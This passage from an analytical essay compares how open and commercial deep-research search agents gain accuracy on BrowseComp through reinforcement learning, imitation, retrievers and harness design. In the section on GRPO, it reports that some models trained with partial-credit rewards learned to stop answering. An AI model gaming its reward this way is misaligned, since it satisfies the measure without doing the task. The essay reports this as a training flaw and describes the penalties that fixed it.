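Here xₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model assigned to it. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for the instructions and tool output, so those add nothing to the sum. Li and colleagues apply the same mask during reinforcement learning.

### From several attempts to a training signal

In the reinforcement stage, the model attempts the same question several times, eight in WebSailor and 16 in DeepDive. A judge model compares each final answer with the reference answer. In the simplest scheme, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. WebSailor splits the reward, giving 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for following the required format. For long reports, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* describes the closest open counterpart to OpenAI's rubric grading. Its rubrics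 change during training to include facts from the model's searches and differences between its replies.

All three of these agents, DeepDive, WebSailor and Marco DeepResearch, learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

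With two right answers in eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other values:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
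| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one. Training then adjusts the model to increase this objective:

J = average over attempts of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it, so it starts at 1. Raising J makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clip function limits how much a few lucky searches can change the model in one update. If ε is 0.2, making a successful attempt more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't raise J any further. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Lu and colleagues set β to zero to encourage exploration.

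Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model finds the right archive on its tenth search and then misreads a date, training discourages the good search along with the mistake. Over thousands of attempts, useful habits should appear more often in successes than in failures, but the training signal is noisy when each attempt includes dozens of searches.

GRPO may not be the best choice of algorithm. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) compared it with two older methods and found it the least stable, although its final accuracy was within half a point of the best. The agents averaged two searches or fewer per question, so the result may not hold for questions that need many searches. The same experiments exposed a flaw in rewarding only the answer. When the reward gave partial credit for overlapping words, some models stopped answering,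 because a missing answer earned the same zero as a wrong one. Deducting 0.1 from the reward when an attempt had no answer, and 0.1 when it had no search, prevented this.

### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

With a simple right-or-wrong reward, if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from them. If the model answers correctly with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

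| Success rate per attempt | System with about this score on BrowseComp | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 16 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | GPT-4o without browsing | 5% | 9% |
| 1.9% | GPT-4o with browsing | 14% | 26% |
| 10% | o1 without browsing | 57% | 81% |

At a 10% success rate, the same number of attempts yields about twelve times as many useful groups as at 0.6%, assuming that all questions are equally hard. A model that solves a fifth of the questions half the time and never solves the rest also has a 10% success rate, but only about 20% of its groups contain a success. Questions can also be too easy. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups are all correct, and the model again learns nothing from them. Li and colleagues removed such questions before training. When a group during training was all right or all wrong, they replaced it with a copy of a mixed group, which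 was two to three times faster than running new questions.

Tobin made a similar point with AI researcher Yann LeCun's analogy, in which pretraining is the cake, supervised learning the frosting and reinforcement learning the cherries on top. Tobin said that around 2015 researchers were "trying to add the cherries before we had the cake".

By this arithmetic, the step from GPT-4o to o1 on BrowseComp, though small in percentage points, may have moved models from a level where reinforcement learning on hard searches was mostly wasted to one where it was practical. This fits Fulford's account, in which her team began training on browsing after reasoning models had done well in mathematics and science. A model like GPT-4o may still have been trainable, because a developer can start with easier questions, such as the synthetic ones. With a browser, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 47% of the synthetic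 WebSailor questions but only 26% of BrowseComp.

Supervised fine-tuning is another way to get the first successes. Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen-2.5-32B by reinforcement, with and without fine-tuning it first. The version without fine-tuning started lower and improved more during training, but it still ended well behind, and the gap was widest on BrowseComp.

A newer model did not need this start. In *DR Tulu 2* (December 2026), Chen, Faria and colleagues trained the small, four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement alone, and it reached 44.6% on BrowseComp. Before any of this training, it already averaged 27.5% in live-web tests across general search, finance and science. If it did as well on the training questions, and they were all equally hard, 92% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. Newer models may already have the search habits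 that older ones had to learn by copying.

### What changes in the searches

The most obvious change is persistence. Lu and colleagues counted tool calls per question on a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions:

| Training of QwQ-32B | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| Supervised, on HotpotQA searches | 20.2 |
| Supervised, on DeepDive searches | 32.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning on HotpotQA | 33.2 |
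| Then reinforcement learning on DeepDive questions | 36.3 |

About nine-tenths of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. In that stage, the model learned to imitate trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode. Imitation can pass on habits that another developer's reinforcement learning produced, so the split between the two stages in an open project doesn't show how much of the skill originated in reinforcement learning.

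More searches help only if they differ, but an agent stuck on one idea may keep rewording the same query. To discourage this, Lu and colleagues reduced the reward by a tenth of the average overlap between queries. They measured overlap as the number of words two queries share divided by the number of distinct words in both. "Island film 1970s dentist composer" and "island film 1970s composer obituary" share four of six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67, so the reward falls by 0.067. With this penalty, the agent made about 14% fewer tool calls and was more accurate late in training. Under the published formula, the model can also learn to vary its searches when every attempt fails. The rewards then differ only because of overlap, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those small differences.

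Reinforcement learning also made agents more consistent. Li and colleagues compared the share of questions WebSailor solved in one attempt with the share it solved at least once in three attempts. Training raised the first share proportionally more than the second, so the agent became more reliable on questions it could already solve occasionally, as the success-rate arithmetic would predict.

Agents may also check their answers more. Li and colleagues noticed that WebSailor often kept searching on easy questions after finding an answer, in many cases to confirm it from another source. Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary training trajectories contain too little checking, so agents accept the first plausible candidate. They had a separate agent verify each intermediate result and the final answer, and send failures back for another try. They merged each exchange into a single trajectory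 for the model to copy. Training on these trajectories added five points on GAIA but less than one on their BrowseComp sample, a difference of one or two questions.

### Live search and simulated search

All these attempts need a search engine. An agent in training often makes more than 100 searches per attempt, and one training run can generate about ten million queries, according to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a post by Ai2, the research institute that led the project. Search companies charge for each query and limit how many a customer can send per second. At Ai2's assumed limit of 300 a second, ten million queries take at least nine hours, however many processors are available. Other groups had the same problem. The software for the first *DR Tulu* (2025) stores results for reuse and schedules searches to stay within the limits. Li and colleagues stopped after 50 training steps because training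 was so slow.

For DR Tulu 2, Ai2 replaced the live web with simulated search environments. Each environment starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. An agent explores the collection from each seed, then writes a question and a way to check the answer. The system then generates queries an agent would be likely to try on that question, runs them once on the real web, and adds the resulting pages to the collection. During training, the model searches only this local collection.

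| | Live web | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average time an attempt spends waiting for search | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

A large company can easily afford a few thousand dollars, so the time saved probably matters more than the money. It allowed Ai2 to train with up to 150 tool calls per attempt and 128,000 tokens of working memory. Earlier open agents trained with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and some with only ten calls.

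The accuracy figures come from the developers and cover one small model, and a 2.8-point gap is weak evidence that simulation is better than the live web. But they suggest that an agent can learn to search the web without using it during training. Earlier agents that trained on local collections often did worse than those with live search. With the same questions, Chen and colleagues got better results from the expanded collection than from a fixed one such as Wikipedia, so the extra pages seem to have helped. They also found that training with a weaker retriever produced more persistent agents, which then did better on the live web. One likely reason is that an agent that finds the right page with its first query gets no practice in trying a second.

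## What does training add when the base model stays the same?

To measure what a stage of training adds, a team has to test the same model before and after it, with the same tools and limits. Zhu and colleagues did this with Marco DeepResearch, an agent with eight billion parameters. It scored 16.5% on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions after supervised fine-tuning and 17.3% after reinforcement learning. That 0.8-point gain is much smaller than the 42-point gap between o1 and deep research. Two other open projects gained 7.7 and 18.5 points from reinforcement learning, but those figures are averages over several tests.

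### Scores before and after each stage

| Agent and starting model | Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco DeepResearch, from Qwen3-8B | BrowseComp, 200 questions | – | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| | BrowseComp-ZH | – | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| | GAIA | – | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| | xBench-DeepSearch | – | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| DR Tulu, from Qwen3-8B | Average of seven tests | 38.6 | 56.0 | 63.7 |
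| DR Tulu 2, from Qwen3.5-4B | Average of ten tests | 30.8 | skipped | 49.3 |

The figures for the first DR Tulu come from Ai2's page for the model, *DR Tulu 8B*. The starting average for DR Tulu 2 comes from a French news summary of the work by Chen and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning raised Marco's score on all four tests, but the gain was smallest and least certain on BrowseComp. It was 0.8 points on a sample of 200 questions, or one or two questions, and chance alone can move either score by about five points. The true gain could be zero or several points, though it is very unlikely to be 20. Zhu and colleagues also did fairly little reinforcement learning, setting aside about 2,000 questions for it, while they had more than 12,000 synthetic ones for the rest of the training. A change to the supervised stage made at least as much difference. When they doubled the length of trajectory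 the model could learn from, to 128,000 tokens, the score on the sample rose from 14.2% to 16.5%.

Marco's published score on the full test is 31.4%, but training explains only about half of it. Test-time methods raised its score on the sample from 17.3% to 32.3%. Published scores of finished agents often combine the effects of training and test-time methods.

The first DR Tulu started from the same model as Marco and went through the same two stages. Ai2 also tested the untrained model with its own search tools, so the harness can't explain the improvement. Across seven tests, which did not include BrowseComp, supervised fine-tuning raised the average score by 17.4 points and reinforcement learning added 7.7, so fine-tuning accounted for about 70% of the gain. The split varied by test. On the test where the model started lowest, fine-tuning raised the score from 5.9 to 38.1 and reinforcement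 learning raised it to 52.8. On another, reinforcement learning added 16 points and fine-tuning added 15. Where the untrained model already scored 70.5, the two stages together added about five points.

Chen and colleagues trained DR Tulu 2 from Qwen3.5-4B without example searches to copy, so its whole gain came from reinforcement learning. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp. If its gain there matched its average gain across tests (0.78 in log-odds), Qwen3.5-4B would have scored about 27% before this training, and reinforcement learning would have added about 18 points. This is an estimate, since gains differ between tests.

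DR Tulu 2 must have gained so much more than Marco partly because Marco had already learned from imitation some of what reinforcement learning could have taught it. DR Tulu 2 probably also had far more practice. *Search More, Think Less* (Qianben Chen, King Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the phone maker OPPO that went through 60 updates of reinforcement learning, with 32 questions per update and eight attempts at each, or about 15,000 attempts in total. At 100 searches per attempt, Ai2's figure of ten million searches for a training run works out at about 100,000 attempts. Some open projects may therefore have made small gains because they lacked the computing power for more reinforcement learning, and a company with more computing power could have gained more.

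### Finished agents of similar size

Most projects are easier to compare by their final scores, so the list below combines results from Zhu and colleagues, the DR Tulu 2 team and *Search More, Think Less*.

| Agent | Parameters | Training for search | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | 32 billion | imitation, then reinforcement | 10.5% |
| WebExplorer | 8 billion | includes reinforcement | 15.7% |
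| OpenSeeker | 30 billion | imitation only | 29.5% |
| WebSailor-V2 | 30 billion | imitation, then reinforcement | 35.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 billion | imitation, then reinforcement | 43.4% |
| DR Tulu 2 | 4 billion | reinforcement only | 44.6% |
| OPPO's agent, up to 300 steps | 30 billion | imitation, then reinforcement | 48.6% |

OpenSeeker scored 29.5% without any reinforcement learning of its own. The three other agents with 30 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning, scored between 6 and 19 points higher. We cannot attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning, because the agents also trained on different questions and ran in different harnesses.

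The two versions of WebSailor show how much those other differences can matter. The second scored 25 points higher than the first after its developers moved from Qwen-2.5 to the newer Qwen3 and rebuilt the training questions. Adding reinforcement learning cannot explain the gain, because both versions went through imitation and then reinforcement learning.

Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 75 steps per question. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) calls the supervised examples "an excellent initialization for the RL phase". The agent averaged 43.4% on BrowseComp over three runs. The report also gives a figure of 59.6%, apparently the share of questions the agent solved at least once in three attempts. If it had a 43.4% chance on every question, it would have solved 82% of them at least once (1 − 0.566³). The reported figure is much lower,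 which means that the agent solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never. Training that only made it reliable on the questions it sometimes solves could add about 16 points. To improve further, it would have to solve questions it had failed three times in a row, and it learns least from those when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

OPPO's agent scored higher than the published result of the model it learned from. Its training examples of searches for short answers came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which *Search More, Think Less* lists at 40.1%. The agent scored about 44% with a limit of 100 steps, using 60 on average, and 48.6% with a limit of 300, using 151. Imitation alone would not be expected to raise the agent's score above DeepSeek-V3.2's. Reinforcement learning is one possible reason for the gain, but the agent also ran several searches in parallel,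 making about 3.5 tool calls per step. That is more than 200 tool calls per question even under the lower limit, compared with 75 for Tongyi DeepResearch.

### Two versions of Kimi K2

A jump as large as the one in early 2025 also happened within one model family. *Search More, Think Less* lists the September 2025 version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at 14.1%. Steel.dev lists Kimi K2 Thinking, released two months later, at 60.2%. The shared name and short interval suggest that they share a base model. The increase is 46 points, or 2.22 in log-odds, almost the same as the 2.27 rise from o1 to deep research.

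The newer version is a reasoning model and the older one is not, so, as with deep research, the comparison can't separate the effect of general training in reasoning from that of specific training in search. The harness may have changed as well. GLM-4.7 gained 15.5 points, or 0.65 in log-odds, from context management alone. If Kimi K2 Thinking gained the same amount in log-odds from context management, the remaining gain of 1.57 would still take a model from 14% to about 44%.

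Published scores can differ even more for what looks like one model. *Search More, Think Less* lists DeepSeek-V3.2 at 40.1%, while Zhu and colleagues list it at 67.6%, although the two may refer to different releases or settings. Kimi K2 is therefore good evidence that a developer can produce a very large rise without a new base model, but much weaker evidence about which part of the post-training caused the rise.

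### Where the copied skill comes from

Imitation provided most of the gain in the first DR Tulu and most of DeepDive's persistence, and the case against reinforcement learning rests on such results. But many of the models that were imitated, such as WebSailor's teacher QwQ-32B and DeepDive's teacher Claude Sonnet 4, had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning. In the *DeepResearch-9K* experiment (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), the students copied Tongyi DeepResearch, whose developers had used reinforcement learning to train it on search. Without that earlier training, there might have been no such searches to copy.

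This reply is convincing for Tongyi DeepResearch, where the earlier reinforcement learning was on search itself. It is less convincing for a general reasoning model such as QwQ-32B, because much of that model's reinforcement learning may have been on mathematics and code. If so, the skill that WebSailor copied came partly from training on something other than search. Reinforcement learning would still deserve credit, but the kind that produced o1 would deserve as much of it as the browsing tasks that OpenAI added for deep research.

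Persistence seems to transfer easily from teacher to student, while the ability to choose good searches and recognise the right answer transfers much less. Claude Sonnet 4 scores only 12.2% on BrowseComp in the list by Zhu and colleagues, yet copying its trajectories was enough to make DeepDive a persistent searcher. Marco's teachers included GLM-5, which scores 75.9%, but Marco still got only 16.5% after copying. A small student may lack the knowledge that its teacher relies on.

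Where the copied searches come from can matter even when the questions and the model being trained stay the same. In *AREX*, Shuqi Lu, Chaofan Li and colleagues (2026) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested this by training two copies of a 122-billion-parameter model. The first copy learned from the team's original set of searches and scored 52.3% on BrowseComp. For the second, the team had an agent partly trained from the same model search for answers to the same questions again. The second copy learned from the new searches that passed the team's checks and scored 57.1%.

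The team suggests that the new searches were easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model would have done anyway. It calls the result preliminary and did not use the method in its final agent. The scores are useful only for comparing the two copies, because this experiment used a simpler harness and less varied training than the final agent did.

At first sight the extra 4.8 points count in favour of imitation, since both copies learned by supervised fine-tuning. But a model that imitates its own successes is doing something very close to reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update follows this rule:

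Change in the model ∝ average over attempts of R × ∇ log P(attempt)

Here R is the reward, and ∇ log P(attempt) is the direction of change that makes an attempt more likely. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, failed attempts add nothing to the average, and the update is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the successful attempts. GRPO also makes failures less likely. The match is only approximate in *AREX*, because the searches came from a partly trained agent and not from the copy that learned from them. Even so, the experiment resembles one slow round of reinforcement learning, and the two methods are less distinct than the usual description of separate stages suggests.

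None of these experiments removes reinforcement learning from an agent's whole history. That would require a base model that learned to search only from recorded searches by people or by a model never trained with reinforcement learning. A high BrowseComp score for such an agent would be strong evidence that imitation is enough.

### Training with and without a supervised start

If reinforcement learning can create search skill, it should work on a model that has not been given example searches to copy. Wu and colleagues tried this on two small base models of three billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model with reinforcement learning alone, and another with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They then tested the trained models on 1,774 of their own synthetic questions, all of which Tongyi DeepResearch had answered wrongly.

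Qwen2.5-3B scored about 12% with reinforcement learning alone and over 20% when supervised training came first. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B did best without supervised training, reaching 22.5%. This was the highest score in the experiment and slightly above the 20.2% of DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. That run used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), instead of GRPO.

The students could answer questions that their teacher had missed, but this does not mean they search better than it does. Tongyi DeepResearch would probably answer some of those questions on a second attempt, just as o1 answered 9.9% of the BrowseComp questions it had already failed. The students also had an easier task than searching the web, because their search tool covered a collection of encyclopedia-style summaries that DeepSeek-V3 had written from the teacher's trajectories.

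Like Qwen2.5-3B, the larger Qwen-2.5 model behind WebSailor did better when its training began with a supervised stage. DR Tulu 2 skipped that stage, but it started from Qwen3.5, a 2026 model whose developers present it as a step towards "native multimodal agents". Qwen3.5 may well have already been trained to use tools before Ai2 began, so "without imitation" describes Ai2's training but may not describe the model's whole history.

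*AREX* allows a rough comparison with DR Tulu 2, because the smaller of its two agents also started from Qwen3.5-4B. This agent learned from stronger models' searches before its reinforcement learning, and it scored 70.7% on BrowseComp, 26 points above DR Tulu 2. Copying looks very valuable on these figures. But *AREX* also has a more elaborate harness. The agent can summarise its progress and clear its working memory whenever it chooses, and if its confidence in an answer is low, it can start another round of research, up to five times. The team measured the effect of both features on the larger agent:

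| Larger AREX agent | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory updates | 59.6% | 69.8% |
| With memory updates | 71.4% | 82.5% |

The trained model is the same in all four cases, and the two features together add 23 points, or 1.16 in log-odds. If the smaller agent benefits equally, it would score about 43% without them, roughly level with DR Tulu 2. This estimate is crude because DR Tulu 2 had its own test settings, but it suggests that most of the 26-point gap comes from the harness. It also suggests that reinforcement learning alone improved Qwen3.5-4B about as much as copying and reinforcement learning combined.

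*AREX* reports a score of 63.8% for Qwen3.5-122B, the larger agent's starting model, which is higher than the trained agent's 59.6% without its two features. The comparison is unfair to the trained agent, which had learned to depend on memory updates, and the 63.8% may itself include some context management. Even so, the comparison means that the rise from 63.8% to 82.5% can't be attributed to training until someone runs the untrained model in the same harness.

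*AREX* also reports what happened when parts of its training were changed one at a time. The full recipe scored 82.5%. Its supervised stage gives extra practice on decisive steps, such as the first search that finds useful evidence or the moment the agent drops a wrong candidate. Replacing these with randomly chosen steps lowered the score to 74.1%. Mixing browsing and reasoning examples from the beginning, instead of teaching browsing first, lowered it to 77.5%, and replacing the paper's own reinforcement algorithm with standard GRPO lowered it to 79.4%. The choice of supervised examples therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Every version included reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much it added.

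### How the gains compare with the 2025 jump

Log-odds put the gains on the same scale as the jump, although they are only approximate for averages over several tests.

| Change | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement after imitation, Marco, BrowseComp sample | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Reinforcement after imitation, first DR Tulu, seven tests | 7.7 | 0.32 |
| Reinforcement alone, DR Tulu 2, ten tests | 18.5 | 0.78 |
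| Kimi K2 to Kimi K2 Thinking, BrowseComp | 46.1 | 2.22 |
| o1 to deep research, BrowseComp | 41.6 | 2.27 |

In the open experiments covered here, reinforcement learning on search added about 1 to 19 points. The largest gain came from a project that skipped imitation and gave its agent a lot of practice. In none of the experiments did this training add close to 50 points by itself.

Yet training may not have had to add that much. If OpenAI's browsing tasks had the same effect as DR Tulu 2's training, 0.78 in log-odds, they would have raised o1's score without tools from 9.9% to only about 19%. But if o1 could have reached 30% with a good harness, as R1 did, the same gain would have taken it to 48%, close to deep research's 51.5%. How much training added depends less on the strength of the reinforcement learning than on how well o1 would have done with proper search tools.

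OpenAI could afford far more training than Ai2, which suggests a larger gain. But o3's better general reasoning accounted for most of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. If at least half of the rise on BrowseComp also came from better reasoning, reinforcement learning on search would have had to supply no more than about 1.1 in log-odds. That is somewhat more than the best open result, but not implausible for a company with OpenAI's resources.

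## How much comes from longer searches and better search tools?

Deep research's score of 51.5% depended on long searches. Allabadi and colleagues, citing OpenAI's results, report that the same agent got only about 10% right with little computation per question. That is almost exactly what o1 scored without web access, so the gap between short and long runs of deep research is about as large as the gap between o1 and deep research's 51.5%.

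The jump could not have happened without long searches. It is harder to tell how much long searches and good tools would have helped a model that OpenAI had not trained to use them. Most comparisons on the live web change the model, the search engine and the harness together. BrowseComp-Plus allows a cleaner comparison because every agent searches the same documents.

### How BrowseComp-Plus was built

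Chen and colleagues gave o3 each of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions together with its answer, and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. It returned no usable evidence for 124 questions. For another 137, the team could not download at least one page. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage behind each clue and judged whether the passages together were enough to answer the question. If not, they spent at least 20 minutes searching for more evidence before giving up. The final set had 830 questions.

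A collection of supporting pages alone would be too easy to search, so the team added distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each query. The collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has, on average, six supporting documents and 76 that only look relevant.

This procedure favours easier questions, because it kept a question only if o3, which already had the answer, or a student could find and document the evidence in a reasonable time. Because o3 found most of the supporting pages, it may also have a small advantage when it searches for them again.

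Scores are therefore higher than on the live web, especially for weak searchers. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a live-web score of 12.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 36.8% on BrowseComp-Plus with a good retriever. For o3, the two scores are 49.7% and 63.5%. The fixed collection works well for comparing two retrievers with the same agent, but it understates the differences between agents.

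### The same agents with a better retriever

Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural retriever that matches text by meaning. When they entered each full question as a single query, BM25 placed 1.2% of the supporting documents in its top five results, and the neural retriever placed 14.5%. Neither can answer these questions alone, so an agent has to break each question up and search for the parts.

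| Agent | Searches per question (neural) | Score with BM25 | Score with neural retriever | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 3.5% | 10.4% | 1.16 |
| Search-R1-32B | 1.7 | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0 | 19.0% | 28.7% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.0 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10.2 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 1.12 |
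| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 0.62 |
| o3 | 24.0 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 0.58 |

The neural retriever raised every score, and most agents searched less with it. GPT-5 and o3, which searched most, gained only about half as much in log-odds as most of the others, perhaps because an agent that keeps searching can make up for poor results. That cannot explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made only six searches per question, gained the least.

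When given the supporting documents, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 93.5%. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% with the documents and 10.4% when it had to search for them, so its low score comes almost entirely from failing to find them. Reading more of each document helps a little. The search tool showed only the start of each document, and adding a second tool that opened whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B gained barely a point, since it opened a document for only about one question in four.

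The choice of retriever may matter less on the real web. To test this, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until the collection was nearly 100 times larger, then reran the two weakest agents. The neural retriever's advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1. These two agents search so little that the result may not hold for o3, but it is still a reason to treat the gains in the table as upper estimates.

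A retriever can also be designed for agents. Ordinary retrievers receive only the query, not the reasoning that the agent wrote before it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (*AgentIR*, 2026) trained a retriever to use both. In one of their examples, an agent searches for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". An ordinary retriever treats this as a search for video game studios, but the agent's reasoning shows that it is looking for a Grammy-winning composer.

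With this retriever, Tongyi DeepResearch rose from 50.7% to 66.3%, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B rose from 49.5% to 67.0%. Both also made fewer searches. The team trained the retriever on searches for synthetic multi-step questions, so part of the gain may come from training on questions like BrowseComp's.

The scores for gpt-oss-120B vary enormously with the tools around it. All of these are for the same 830 questions and the same model weights:

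| Retriever | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | original | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | original | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | original, newer software for running the model | 49.5% |
| AgentIR-4B | original, newer software for running the model | 67.0% |
| AgentIR-4B | new harness | 79.4% |

The third row is a reason to be cautious about small differences between published scores. When Chen and colleagues updated only the software that runs the model, the model made 29 searches per question instead of 18 and gained 6.6 points. The last row comes from *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its harness lets the model open pages, look for a phrase within them and continue for up to 500 turns.

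From top to bottom, the rise is 2.26 in log-odds, the same size as the 2025 jump. Better tools can clearly produce a rise that large for some models. But OpenAI had already optimised gpt-oss-120B for search tools, and BM25 with a single search tool is a low starting point. GPT-4o and deep research could both search the live web, so the improvement in retrieval between them was probably much smaller.

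### More searches per question

With the neural retriever, the number of searches predicts the score surprisingly well at first. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which come from two companies, all made about nine or ten searches per question and scored within two points of each other. The two agents that made fewer than two searches per question both scored 10.4%.

The gpt-oss models allow a closer look because they have three settings for reasoning effort. Chen and colleagues ran two sizes of the model at each setting:

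| Model | | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Score | 13.4% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| | Searches | 1.9 | 13.6 | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Score | 24.9% | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| | Searches | 2.2 | 9.6 | 18.4 |

Raising effort from low to high added 1.23 in log-odds for the smaller model and 0.82 for the larger one. Most of this gain came from the step to medium effort. The step from medium to high added another nine or ten searches but only about five points. The smaller model at medium effort beat the larger one at low effort. The effort setting changes both how long the model reasons and how often it searches, so these results cannot show how much each contributed.

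The number of searches alone does not explain o3's score. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B made as many searches as o3 but scored 34.6% to o3's 63.5%. By this measure, o3 got far more out of each search, whether by choosing better queries or by recognising useful results.

Reinforcement learning on search does not always produce a persistent agent. Search-R1's developers trained it this way, but on easier questions, and it scored 10.4%, the same as Qwen3-32B, a general model. The comparison is loose because Search-R1 started from an older Qwen model. Still, training a model on questions it can answer with one or two searches does little to teach it to make twenty.

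Raising the search limit after training barely helps such agents. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) tested Search-R1 and three related training methods, and found that allowing more searches than in training added at most 0.3 points. When the limit was 32 searches in both training and testing, the agents used only four to eight on average, and three of the four methods did worse than with a limit of four.

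### Better harnesses without any training

Allabadi's team used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, throughout and went from zero to six correct answers on 60 questions. The original open-source harness made one search, read the top result and wrote an answer. The new version split each question into smaller ones, revised its plan after each result and put the answer in the required format.

A score of six out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 20%. In the follow-up test on 20 questions, the score fell from five to one when Allabadi and colleagues removed either the smaller questions or the revised planning, which suggests that the search strategy mattered as well as the format. The agent might also have done better with more time, as it reached the time limit on a quarter of the 60 questions.

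*BrowseMaster* gained much more with DeepSeek's R1. Its harness has a planner, which decides what to look for, and an executor, which searches by writing short programs. The planner receives only the executor's findings. The executor can use ready-made functions that run many searches at once and test each page against a condition. For the earlier film question, it could collect the 200 island films and check every director in a loop, instead of having the model look at each film in turn.

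| Parts of the harness | Score on 200 questions |
|---|---|
| Executor | 9.5% |
| Executor and planner | 11.0% |
| Executor and search functions | 15.0% |
| All three | 30.0% |

Neither addition did much alone, but together they added 20.5 points, probably because an agent needs both a planner to decide what is worth collecting and a fast executor to collect it. If R1 is a fair stand-in for o1, an outside team that tried one improvement at a time in 2024 might easily have concluded that harnesses made little difference.

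### Several attempts and several agents

Another way to use more computation is to run an agent on a question many times and choose among its answers. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, tried this on 100 BrowseComp questions. GLM-4.5 got 16% right with one attempt at each question, and 67% right at least once with 32 attempts at each. As with Tongyi DeepResearch, the questions varied greatly in difficulty, and about a third were close to impossible for this model.

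An agent that finds the right answer in some of its attempts still has to pick it out. The simplest method is a vote. Suppose three of eight attempts at the film question name the right film. That film wins if the other five attempts name five different films, but loses if four of them name the same famous film that fits most of the clues. For GLM-4.5, a vote among 32 attempts was right for 40.8% of the questions, well short of 67%.

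Zeng and colleagues did better by having the model check each proposed answer against the clues. GLM-4.5 used about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to check one. More attempts raised the vote's accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%, using about 560 extra tool calls per question. Adding the checks instead raised it to 45% with about 100 extra calls.

With their largest set-up, GLM-4.5 scored 54%, slightly above deep research. This score is probably a little high, because the team chose the search limits that gave each model its best result, apparently on the same questions used to measure it. There were only 100 questions, so chance could also move the score by about ten points either way.

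Alibaba's developers used a similar method for Tongyi DeepResearch. They ran several agents in parallel and had another model combine their reports, which raised the score from 43.4% to 58.3%, according to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*.

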